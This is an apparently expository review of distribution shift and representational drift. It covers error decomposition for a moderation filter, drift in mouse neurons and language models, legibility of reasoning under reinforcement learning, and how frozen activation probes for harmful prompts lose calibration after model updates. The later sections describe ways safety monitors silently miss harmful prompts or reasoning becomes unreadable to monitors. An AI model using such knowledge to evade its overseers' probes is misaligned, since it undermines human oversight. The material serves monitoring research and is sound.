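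Their experiments tested eight learners on eleven standard data sets, with 1,000 repetitions. They crossed two input distributions with two labeling rules to produce real drift, virtual drift or both. Each kind of drift lowered accuracy for every learner on every data set, except that two linear learners gave inconclusive results on one data set under virtual drift. An operator therefore couldn't tell from a fall in accuracy which kind of drift had occurred, although the right response depends on the kind. Compared with a baseline without drift, training on both windows together reduced accuracy after real drift but caused no clear loss after virtual drift. A later paper, *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023), shows that no universal drift detector exists for supervised learning.

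### The labeling standard as a third factor

The forum's table treats each year's data as one block, but the block contains both messages and verdicts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a fixed model's change in loss into a part due to a change in the inputs and a part due to a change in how inputs are labeled, by comparing the old and new losses on a shared distribution of inputs. This works only for kinds of input that occur in both periods. If this year's slang did not exist last year, we cannot tell from last year's verdicts how moderators would have judged it then.

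An operator with access to the moderators can also ask them to rejudge the old messages by today's standard. Suppose this raises the old filter's error on those messages from 5 to 8 percent and lowers the new filter's from 8 to 5. The new filter had seemed worse on the old messages because it was following the new standard, while the stored verdicts reflected the old one. Under today's standard, each filter's error is one point higher on the new messages than on the old ones (9 versus 8 percent for the old filter, 6 versus 5 for the new), so the interaction in the original table was entirely between the model and the standard.

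With the same original four numbers, the second round of judging could instead have left the new filter's error at 8 percent. The update would then have made the filter worse on old messages by either standard.

Verdicts can also change while the written standard stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, kept a set of machine-learning research proposals and the scoring instructions fixed and changed only the judge. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed, and the new version gave 93 percent of all proposals the same score. The direction of the shift can also differ between model families, so an operator can't assume one and correct for it. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed proposals, but the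 two showed no clear difference on the main pool.

Lesort and colleagues use the term "criterion drift" for a related change in training, in which the data stay the same but the learning criterion, such as the loss, changes. This affects the learner in the same way as real drift, because the behavior it should produce has changed. The algorithm or its designer makes this change, so a developer can record it when it happens.

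### What the operator has to keep

Two models, two sets of messages and two standards give eight possible error rates. Few operators can measure all eight, and which ones they can measure depends on what they stored before the change.

| Question | Comparison | What to keep | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without the update? | Old model on new messages, with new labels | A working copy of the old model | Whether the update helped on today's messages |
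| Did the update damage earlier abilities? | Both models on old messages, with old labels | Old messages and their labels | Whether a gain on new cases hides a loss on old ones |
| Did the verdicts change? | Today's labeler on old messages, against the old labels | Old messages and their labels | Whether the model got worse or the labeler became stricter |
| How would last year's labeler treat today's messages? | Old labeler on new messages | The old labeler | How much of the change on new kinds of message comes from the labeler |

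Whether an operator has lost the old model or the old messages can reverse the conclusion. In the 5-9-8-6 example, an operator who kept the old model but deleted the old messages knows the 5 from past records and can measure the 9 and the 6, and so will conclude that the world got harder and the update helped. An operator who kept the messages but not the model has the 5, the 8 and the 6, and will conclude that the update did harm and the world got easier. Neither can calculate the interaction. Saving the old model's verdicts takes less storage than saving the model, but those verdicts cover only messages the model has already processed.

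The old labeler is often the hardest item to keep. An operator can store a judge if its weights are available, but can't store a team of moderators, and their written guidelines are only a rough substitute. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that stored messages with fixed human labels can at least reveal a change in the judge, because changes in the monitored product cannot affect the judge's scores on those messages.

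New labels also take time to arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the examples of fraud revealed by a later chargeback and loans that default months after the lending decision. Until the labels arrive, an operator has only the comparison on old data, which can be run before releasing an update. The same paper distinguishes real changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, such as a failed join that leaves a group of columns empty. Keeping the raw records as well as the processed inputs helps an operator tell these apart, which matters because a pipeline fault requires repairing the pipeline instead of retraining the model.

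Even if everything is stored, the comparison does not account for the model's influence on the new messages. If users write differently because of the filter, the world term includes an indirect effect of the model.

### Changes that no output can reveal

All of these comparisons use the model's outputs, so they miss changes like the earlier rotation of the filter's embeddings with a matching rotation of the readout. The same cancellation works for any invertible matrix A. Let f_0 compute the old representation, let g_0 be the old readout, and define

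f_1(x) = A f_0(x) and g_1(z) = g_0(A⁻¹z)

The new model's output is then g_0(A⁻¹A f_0(x)) = g_0(f_0(x)), which is exactly the old output, for every possible input.

For example, suppose the filter represents a message as (2, 1) and scores it with the weights (1, −1), which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the representation to (−1, 2) and the weights to (1, 1), and the score is still −1 + 2 = 1. The filter's behavior is unchanged, but a readout that still used the old weights would give −1 − 2 = −3 and classify the message the opposite way.

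Both filters have the same error on any set of messages, by any standard, so the learner term is zero in every comparison and larger test sets won't help. A large change in the representation therefore doesn't prove harm. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) rotated the vectors at a middle layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average squared distance between the old and new vectors reached about 700,000, although a matching change to the next layer would preserve every output. CKA, a similarity score that compares the pattern of relations among inputs and ignores rotation, stayed at its maximum throughout.

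High similarity doesn't prove that the model still works, either. Han trained a corrupted language model's representations to match those of the original until CKA reached about 0.99. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's. When Han instead trained it to match the original's outputs, its first choice of next word matched the original's 98 percent of the time.

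Rotations work in a real transformer, but some other matrices don't, because normalization steps between the layers can interfere. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that one can rotate the internal vectors of a whole language model, adjust the weights to match, and get identical outputs. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same property to make models easier to run with 4-bit numbers. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact rotation and a readout that matches it, but the possibility limits what anyone can infer about a model's internal vectors from its outputs alone.

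A representation can also gain information that the readout ignores. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) proves that a model's outputs determine a property of its representation only if every permitted pair of representation and readout that produces those outputs has that property. He illustrates this by adding extra coordinates to an image classifier's representation and giving them no weight in the readout. The classifier's answers stayed the same, but a probe's accuracy at recognizing how an image had been transformed rose from 59 to 79 percent. An updated cruelty filter could likewise start to encode a writer's age without changing any of its verdicts.

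Richer outputs constrain the representation more. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes common language models. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the representations and the output vectors both span the whole space. Spanning the space requires more possible outputs than internal dimensions, so a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens can meet the condition, but a cruelty filter with two verdicts and thousands of dimensions cannot. Almost equal probabilities aren't enough, since the researchers construct pairs of models whose outputs are arbitrarily close but whose representations stay far from any linear match.

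## How a model's representations move during continual training

Matched rotations and unused coordinates are possible in principle, but we can't infer from them what ordinary training does to a network's internal vectors. Neuroscientists who study a similar question in animals use the term "representational drift" for a gradual change in how neurons respond to the same thing while the animal's behavior stays the same.

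van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, apply this definition to artificial networks. A representation drifts if the network's vectors for a task change but its performance on that task does not. If performance improves or declines, they call the change learning or forgetting. They also require the changes to accumulate, which excludes fluctuations that soon reverse, such as those due to shifting attention.

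By this definition, the cruelty filter's representations drift if an update changes its vectors for the forum's messages but the filter still judges those messages as accurately as before. If it starts to miss insults, the change counts as forgetting. The vectors alone aren't enough to tell which has happened. Machine-learning researchers often use "drift" more loosely, for any change in the representation of the same input between two versions of a model, and report behavior separately. The looser sense suits a network that performs many tasks, because one update can harm its performance on some tasks and not others.

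### Unstable neurons in animals

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analyzes recordings from mice that ran the same virtual maze for weeks, after they had learned the task and their performance was steady. Individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation, fire at particular places in the maze. Of the neurons strongly tuned to location, 60 percent changed their tuning within two weeks and 80 percent within 30 days.

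The population still encoded the mouse's position. On any one day, a weighted sum of the recorded neurons' activity estimated it with an average error of 47 cm, compared with about 1.5 m by chance. Weights fitted on one day gave worse estimates on other days, and the error grew with the time between them. But when Rule and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to several days together, it did only slightly worse than weights fitted to each day separately. In simulations of random drift, a single set of weights did much worse. So some, but not all, of the drift was in directions that don't affect such a weighted sum.

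Small corrections made up for the rest. A simulated readout neuron that adjusted its weights after every prediction error kept up by changing them about 10 percent a day, compared with the roughly 93 percent it would have needed if the drift had been random. These corrections used the mouse's true position as feedback, so they depended on correct labels, just as repairs to the cruelty filter depend on the moderators.

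In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) simulated a readout that receives correct labels only on the first day. After that, it has to infer changes in the neurons' tuning from which neurons fire together. If a neuron starts firing with a different set of neurons, its tuning has probably changed. Each neuron prefers one direction on a circle, and the correlations between neurons reveal only the angles between their preferences. If all the preferences rotated together by 30 degrees, the correlations would stay the same. The readout therefore also has to assume that today's tuning is close to yesterday's.

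At the same overall rate of drift, this readout did better when a few neurons made large jumps than when all of them changed slightly, because noise easily hides small changes. Micou and O'Leary found evidence of such jumps in recordings from the parietal and visual cortex of mice. Even so, a readout that receives only neural activity can't always distinguish a change in the code from a change in the animal's surroundings, and a drift test on stored embeddings has the same problem.

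Some neurons hardly drift. The review by van der Veldt and colleagues describes neurons in bats whose spatial tuning stays exceptionally stable on fixed flight routes, and face-selective neurons in monkeys that keep the same tuning for months. Drift is strongest in the hippocampus, a region important for recent memories, and weaker in sensory and motor areas. How new learning affects drift is unclear. In one study of mice, exposure to new environments slowed drift in the representation of a familiar one, but a study of artificial networks suggested that learning more tasks speeds up drift.

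### Networks that keep changing after they have learned

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found a similar pattern in the language model OpenCoder-1.5B during its original training on two trillion tokens of text and code. For each of 169 elements of the Python programming language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly to it. For 16 of these elements, grammar largely determines a nearby token, so the model's loss on that token measures how well it has learned the rule. This loss stopped falling within the first 4 percent of training.

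For each of the 169 elements, the associated set of neurons never stabilized. In a typical set, only 14 percent of the neurons present 4 percent of the way through training remained at the end. At the end of training, removing the current set raised the model's loss clearly more than removing a random set of the same size, but removing the old set did not. The information remained easy to read, since a probe refitted at each of three checkpoints recognized the elements with more than 99 percent accuracy.

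This kind of drift is possible because many different sets of weights compute the same function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full range of such weights for a two-layer linear network. They showed that the network's internal vectors can take almost any arrangement, including the outline of an elephant, without changing its answers to the training examples. If the network also has to tolerate noise in its weights, similarities among the vectors have to reflect the structure of the task.

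How far representations drift also depends on how the training protects old knowledge. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks and showed each version the same images from the first task. With a strong penalty on changing important weights, the representations barely moved, but the network learned later tasks poorly. With replay, the network stayed accurate on earlier tasks while its representations moved further with each new task. In a separate network trained on 18 cognitive tasks with replay, accuracy was almost always at least 95 percent, but the correlation between early and late representations of the same trials fell to 0.59.

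An operator might want to hold representations in place so that old readouts keep working. Si and Qin tested this by adding a penalty for moving the first task's representations during replay. Accuracy on the first task stayed about the same, but the stronger the penalty, the worse the network learned new tasks. They caution that the penalty may have restricted learning in other ways, and that a different one might interfere less with new learning.

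### How drift adds up and when it changes an answer

Small updates can have very different effects when they accumulate. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, describes this with a few exact equations. A linear layer multiplies its input k by a weight matrix W to produce the response kW. If both change, the change in the response is

k_new W_new − k_old W_old = k_old (W_new − W_old) + (k_new − k_old) W_new

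The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the layer's input stays fixed. The second is the effect of drift in that input, passed through the new weights. For example, if the input goes from 2 to 2.5 and the weight from 3 to 3.2, the response rises from 6 to 8. The weight change contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the input drift contributes 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. (As with the forum's error rates, changing the order gives slightly different shares, here 0.5 and 1.5.)

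Each layer's input comes from the layers before it, so an update to an early layer can change the response of a later layer whose own weights are frozen. This limits a family of editing methods that choose weight changes that preserve a layer's output for inputs stored from earlier knowledge. If earlier layers change too, the same text no longer produces the stored inputs.

Let v_j be the change in a message's representation during update j. The total drift e is the sum of these changes, and its squared length is

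‖e‖² = Σ_j ‖v_j‖² + 2 Σ_{a<b} v_a · v_b

Suppose 100 updates each move the representation by 0.01. If they all point in the same direction, the total drift is 1.0. If each is at right angles to all the others, the total is sqrt(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. If later updates reverse earlier ones, the total can be close to zero. A monitor that compares each version only with the previous one measures 0.01 at every update in all three cases. To tell them apart, the operator needs to store the original version's representations of a fixed set of reference inputs, then compare them with each later version's representations of the same inputs.

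Even the total doesn't determine whether an answer changes, because direction matters too. Suppose the cruelty filter is a language model that answers "cruel" or "harmless". Its output layer has a vector for each answer, and the answer whose vector has the larger dot product with the representation wins (ignoring any constant offset). The margin m is the score for "cruel" minus the score for "harmless". If a is the vector for "cruel" minus the vector for "harmless", and the output layer stays frozen, then

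m_new = m_old + a · e

Let a be (3, 4) and the old margin be 2. A drift of (−0.3, −0.4) changes the margin by −0.9 − 1.6 = −2.5, to −0.5, so the answer flips to "harmless". A drift of (4, −3) is ten times as long but changes the margin by 12 − 12 = 0, so the answer stays the same.

The shortest distance to the boundary between the two answers is 2/5 = 0.4. A hundred updates of 0.01 at right angles to one another produce a total drift of 0.1, which is too small to change the answer. If the updates all point straight at the boundary, the 41st changes the answer. With more than two possible answers, the same calculation applies to each alternative answer, and any drift shorter than the distance to the nearest boundary is certain to leave the answer unchanged.

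### Learning seven languages in three ways

Wu measured drift in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 125 billion parameters plus a large memory table. The model looks up rows of this table using the latest two or three tokens. It learned to inflect words in seven languages, with 5,000 examples per language, one after another from Northern Sami to Amharic.

In one version of the experiment, training changed only the memory table. In the second, Wu trained the same low-rank adapter on each language in turn. In the third, Wu trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the model's weights before starting the next language.

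To measure changes in the base model, Wu gave the original and later versions the same 128 math problems and 64 programming problems. Relative drift is

sqrt( Σ ‖h_new − h_old‖² / Σ ‖h_old‖² )

where h is the vector entering the frozen output layer and the sums run over the problems. At 100 percent, the changes are about as long as the original vectors.

| What training changed | Drift on math, after one language and after seven | Drift on code, after one and after seven | Mean drift on learned languages | Mean rise in loss on learned languages |
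|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 25%, 26% | 13%, 15% | 39% | 0.31 |
| Merged adapters | 45%, 64% | 25%, 35% | 30% | 0.16 |
| One shared adapter | 46%, 97% | 25%, 39% | 38% | 0.30 |

The last two columns cover the six languages after which training continued. For each language, Wu measured drift and loss relative to the version of the model that had just learned it.

Drift from the memory table stayed about level after the first language. Later updates largely reversed earlier ones, though the individual updates were not especially small. On math, the squared total drift was only 15 percent of the sum of the squared updates, whereas updates at right angles to each other would give 100 percent. This ratio was about 40 percent for the merged adapters and 56 percent for the shared one, so their updates partly canceled too, but their drift still grew, though unevenly. The merged adapters'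 drift on math peaked at 76 percent after five languages.

The memory table protects general abilities because a text that uses none of the rewritten rows passes through the model exactly as before. But seven similar tasks in the same chat format are a limited test of whether the drift stays bounded, because more varied tasks would probably rewrite more of the table and affect more kinds of text. The protection also came with lower scores on the languages being trained. After training on Northern Sami, the model with the updated table got 13 of 64 test words right, compared with 31 or 32 for the adapters. At the end of the sequence, it averaged 57 percent across all seven languages, compared with 66 percent for the shared adapter and 69 percent for the merged ones.

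Large drift on the math problems didn't necessarily make the model worse at them. The original model solved 71 of the 128. The shared adapter and the merged adapters both moved the representations a long way, but the model solved 32 problems with the shared adapter and 94 with the merged ones. With the memory table, it solved 68. Much of the difference came from whether the grading program could read the format of the model's final answer.

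Drift on math and code also poorly predicted how much the model forgot of its new languages. The memory table caused the least drift on math and code but about as much forgetting of the new languages as the shared adapter. Drift on a language's own test inputs predicted forgetting much better. Its rank correlation with the rise in loss was 0.85 across the 18 combinations of language and method, and 0.71 in a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B. With the memory table, these inputs drifted because training on later languages rewrote rows that they used, including rows for the chat format that all the tasks shared.

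These correlations may partly reflect age, since the languages learned first had the most time to drift and be forgotten during later training. The main results also come from a single run with one order of languages. Still, an operator who wants early warning about the cruelty filter should choose reference inputs that resemble the forum's messages, because the model's representations of general text may barely drift while the filter's verdicts get worse.

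### What similarity scores leave out

Many researchers compare representations with CKA, the similarity score that stayed at its maximum when Han rotated a language model's vectors. The linear version first subtracts the average vector from all the representations. It then makes a table K of the dot products between every pair of inputs, one table for each model, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

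CKA = Σ_{ij} K_old(i,j) K_new(i,j) / (‖K_old‖ ‖K_new‖)

A rotation preserves every dot product, so the tables are identical and CKA is 1, even if a fixed readout now gives the opposite classification, as it did after the quarter turn in the earlier example. A half turn reverses the sign of every score from a fixed readout, so if the boundary is at zero, every classification flips, but CKA is still 1.

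Subtracting the average also hides any shift that all inputs share. If an update adds the same vector to every message's representation, a fixed readout raises or lowers all scores by the same amount. The filter may become stricter or more lenient for every message while CKA remains 1.

CKA can also be low for a model that still works well. In Wu's experiment, the merged adapters had the lowest CKA on math, 0.13, compared with 0.37 for the shared adapter. But their direct drift was smaller than the shared adapter's, and the model solved more math problems than before.

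A measure that ignores rotation, such as CKA, is more useful when the readout can adapt than when it is fixed. Si and Qin found that relations among images, as measured by CKA, were much more stable than the individual vectors. This helps explain how a network can keep its old abilities if its later layers continue to train. For a fixed readout, such as an old probe or a frozen output layer, the relevant change is in its scores, which an operator can measure directly by running it on the reference inputs.

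### Language drift under reinforcement learning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If training rewards only the answer, the wording of the reasoning can change as long as it still leads the model to the right result. Similarly, when training depends only on the outputs, hidden vectors can change as long as they still produce the right outputs.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine how far this can go under two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example solutions, including their reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They define language drift as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence

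LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for question x, and π is the model's distribution. The divergence becomes large when the model gives very little probability to something people might well write.

They prove that reinforcement learning of this kind permits unlimited drift. They consider a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, then gives the answer most likely to earn the reward. As more of this model is blended into the starting model, the expected reward never falls, but the probability of all normal reasoning approaches zero. This shows that training could take such a path without losing reward, but not that it tends to.

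For supervised fine-tuning, drift provably has a finite upper limit if the training distribution gives every possible text at least some probability and the model's loss on that distribution never rises. Under these assumptions, the model cannot almost rule out normal language, because its loss would then be too high. The limit depends on the training distribution and the starting model, and it may be large. Fine-tuning on strange examples can still teach a model to write strangely.

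According to a further theorem, any cap on language drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a conflict between performance and readable reasoning, but their definition of drift also counts changes in the answers. To reach the highest reward, a model must give the best answer with probability 1. People sometimes give other answers, so the divergence between the model and people is infinite even if the model's reasoning looks entirely human.

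This effect can be tiny. Suppose people get a question wrong once in 100 attempts and the model gets it wrong once in a million, with the same kind of reasoning. The divergence is then only about 0.08, and each further tenfold reduction in the model's errors adds about 0.02. The theorem therefore doesn't show that making reasoning readable must reduce reward by much. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how steep the trade-off is, and their experiments don't test it. They do cite one practical case, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek discouraged such mixing while training the successor, R1, the reasoning became more readable but performance suffered.

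They compared the two training methods on grade-school math problems, using small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with five runs per model and method. They cut off each chain of thought at several points and asked three other language models to guess the final answer from the partial text, without seeing the question. They considered a trained model's reasoning more legible the more often these guesses matched the answer it gave, whether or not that answer was correct.

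The area between the two legibility curves summarizes the difference, and a negative value means that reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than fine-tuning. The value was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen. The pattern remained among versions with similar accuracy. In one example, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25 and still reached the right answer.

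Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how much each had to learn. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61 percent of the problems but often kept writing after its answer, so learning to stop accounted for much of its improvement. Llama and Gemma could solve fewer than 10 percent and had to find new ways of reasoning. Three small models on one data set are weak evidence for this explanation. The comparison with fine-tuned models also does not show how much of the gap came from reinforcement learning making the reasoning less clear, and how much from human-written examples making it clearer.

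The researchers also gave the partial reasoning to models from the other runs of the same training. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than fine-tuned models, which suggests that each run had developed its own way of writing. For Qwen, the result was the opposite. A developer who wants to monitor a model's reasoning therefore can't assume that another copy, trained on the same problems from the same starting point, can follow it.

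## Reading a changed model with an old probe

An operator who trains a probe on a model's representations often keeps using it after the model changes. The probe's weights and its alarm threshold stay the same, but the vectors it receives do not. A linear probe gives an input x the score

s(x) = w · f(x) + b

and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold T. Suppose the forum's operator trained such a probe to detect hostility from the cruelty filter's internal vectors, and then updated the filter. As with the frozen output layer earlier, only the part of the drift that lies along w changes the score. Several researchers measured in 2026 how much damage ordinary updates do.

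### How often old probes fail

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested old probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, whether it contained personal information, whether it described a high-stakes situation, and whether it was an unsafe request or a safe one that looked unsafe.

Five of the twelve kinds of update quantized the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven fine-tuned it. Three used low-rank adapters, three merged those same adapters into the weights, and one trained an adapter on an already quantized model. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 completed combinations, or cells.

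Duan evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random prompt with the property than to a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Cells with a large drop | Cells left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8 to 3.3% | none |
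| Low-rank adapters | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same adapters, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Merging the adapters made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the operator runs the adapter. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because it is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is not.

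Across all updates, 57 percent of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 36 percent for harmfulness, 21 percent for high stakes and 8 percent for unsafe requests. Some of the updates trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which may have added to the damage to those probes. But training a model on a behavior doesn't always break the matching probe, since an adapter trained on refusals left the probe for unsafe requests comparatively stable.

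Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. The updated models' representations therefore still contained the distinction, but the old probes' directions no longer matched it.

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells are less evidence than they appear to be, because they come from only four training runs on each of two models. The merged adapters repeat the unmerged ones, and the other cells come from testing the same runs with different properties, layers and overlapping probes.

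*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much smaller losses. The experiment used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other had learned to reason from 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to the successors. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second collection of prompts, not used in training, the change was −0.015 to +0.053.

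A rotation of 35 degrees sounds large, but it costs a probe less than one might expect. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them. Let d′ be that separation, measured in units of the clouds' spread, and let Φ be the cumulative standard normal distribution. Then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

On the successor of Llama-3.1-8B trained on samples from DeepSeek-R1, a new probe had an AUC of 0.930, or a d′ of 2.09. The direction had rotated by 35 degrees, so the old probe should keep 82 percent of this separation, which gives a d′ of 1.71 and an AUC of 0.886. The old probe's actual AUC was 0.897, compared with 0.908 on the original model. In all four model families, the old probe kept somewhat more separation on this kind of successor than the angle predicts, possibly because part of the rotation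 was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

Duan's and Tsatsos's results differ less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that contain similar alarming words, and Duan used the same collection for the most stable of the four properties. Tsatsos also chose layers where safe and unsafe prompts were easiest to separate, while Duan's figures cover six fixed layers, whether or not they suited the property.

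The probes that Tsatsos tested did get worse in one respect, flagging more harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42 percent of these prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the successors trained with DeepSeek-R1's samples.

### An unchanged ranking with more false alarms

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. But doing so can change the number of alarms a lot, because it changes how many scores reach the threshold.

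Suppose the scores of harmless messages on the forum follow a standard normal distribution, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33 so that 1 percent of them exceed it. The scores of hostile messages follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 3. The AUC is then 0.98, and the probe catches 75 percent of hostile messages. An update that shifts every score by the same amount leaves the AUC at 0.98 but changes the error rates. If it adds 1, the roughly 9 percent of harmless messages that used to score above 1.33 set off alarms. With 100,000 harmless messages a day, the moderators would get about 9,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. If the update subtracts 1 instead, false alarms almost disappear, but the probe catches only 37 percent of hostile messages.

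Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold so that 1 percent of harmless prompts would exceed it, and then replaced the model. They tested two of the updates twice, with different prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons.

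The worst case was the step from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, and none of these probes had failed by Duan's criteria.

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUC, before and after |
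|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over many random splits of the harmless prompts, so the top one is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

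The last row shows a shift in the dangerous direction. The probe flagged fewer prompts, which an operator might welcome, but it did so because it was missing almost two-thirds of harmful prompts instead of a quarter. The result is very close to the invented example in which every score fell by 1.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons that mostly went from a base model to its chat version. In nine others, which mostly started from chat models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim can't tell how much of this difference comes from chat training, because they also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups. Whether false alarms rise or fall can also depend on how the operator extracts the vectors. Updating the chat version of Llama-3-8B to version 3.1 doubled false alarms when the probe used an average over the user's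 message, but cut them by at least half when it used only the last position of the prompt, though Shire and Kim had also chosen the layer again for that second test.

The drop in AUC also depends on the layer, and was up to 0.106 outside the layers that Shire and Kim had selected for their clear separation. This supports the idea that Duan's use of fixed layers explains part of the greater damage in that study, but the two studies also differ in models, data and fine-tuning, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

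An old probe can become less reliable even when the old and new representations are very similar. Between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the probe's false-alarm rate tripled.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model themselves, on either general instructions or data about safe behavior. After 25 training steps on one of the safety collections, the average vector for harmless prompts had moved by 51 units, measured in standard deviations of the features. The shift was almost at right angles to the probe (cosine 0.041), but it was large enough to move the average about 2.1 units toward "harmful" (51 × 0.041). Training on general instructions moved the average by 29 units, but only about −0.04 units along the probe (cosine −0.0013). At the worst layer, false alarms reached 21 times their target after the safety training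 and 1.6 times after the general training. These figures come from single training runs, but they fit the worrying possibility that training a model to be safer disturbs a probe for harm more than unrelated training does.

### Checking the threshold without new labels

Most of the change in false alarms came from two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. If these go from μ_0 and σ_0 to μ_1 and σ_1, the simplest model moves each old score s to

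s′ = μ_1 + (s − μ_0) × σ_1 / σ_0

and counts how many of the new scores reach T. Shire and Kim registered predictions about this model's accuracy for 63 combinations of update and layer before they saw the results. It came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90 percent of them, compared with 73 percent for a model that shifted the mean but left the spread alone. Many of those rates had hardly changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved, the figures were 77 and 41 percent.

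The spread matters because a 1 percent threshold lies far out in the tail. In the forum example, a 30 percent increase in spread with no change in the mean would raise the false alarm rate from 1 to 3.7 percent. Less extreme thresholds are usually less sensitive to such changes. Adding 1 to every score multiplies the false alarm rate by about nine at a 1 percent threshold, but by about five at a 5 percent threshold.

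This leads to a simple check. The operator stores the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, runs them through the new model, and calculates

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ_1)/σ_1)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_0)/σ_0)]

The shift of +1 in the example gives a G of about 9. Shire and Kim raised an alarm if G was at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across the layers of the models in their first group, this rule flagged 92 percent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had actually doubled or halved, and passed 90 percent of the others. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold worked about as well as G. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged 2 percent of the cases with a doubled or halved rate. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores flagged 97 percent of them but passed only 54 percent of the others, since it responds to any change in the distribution, including changes far from the threshold.

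### Carrying class averages forward

Years earlier, researchers in continual learning had faced the same problem of an outdated classifier, but theirs relied on class prototypes rather than a probe. A class prototype is the average representation of a class's training examples, and the system assigns each new input to the class with the nearest prototype. Training on new classes changes the network's representations, so the stored prototypes no longer match the averages for their classes. The system can't recompute them if privacy rules or lack of memory prevent it from keeping old examples.

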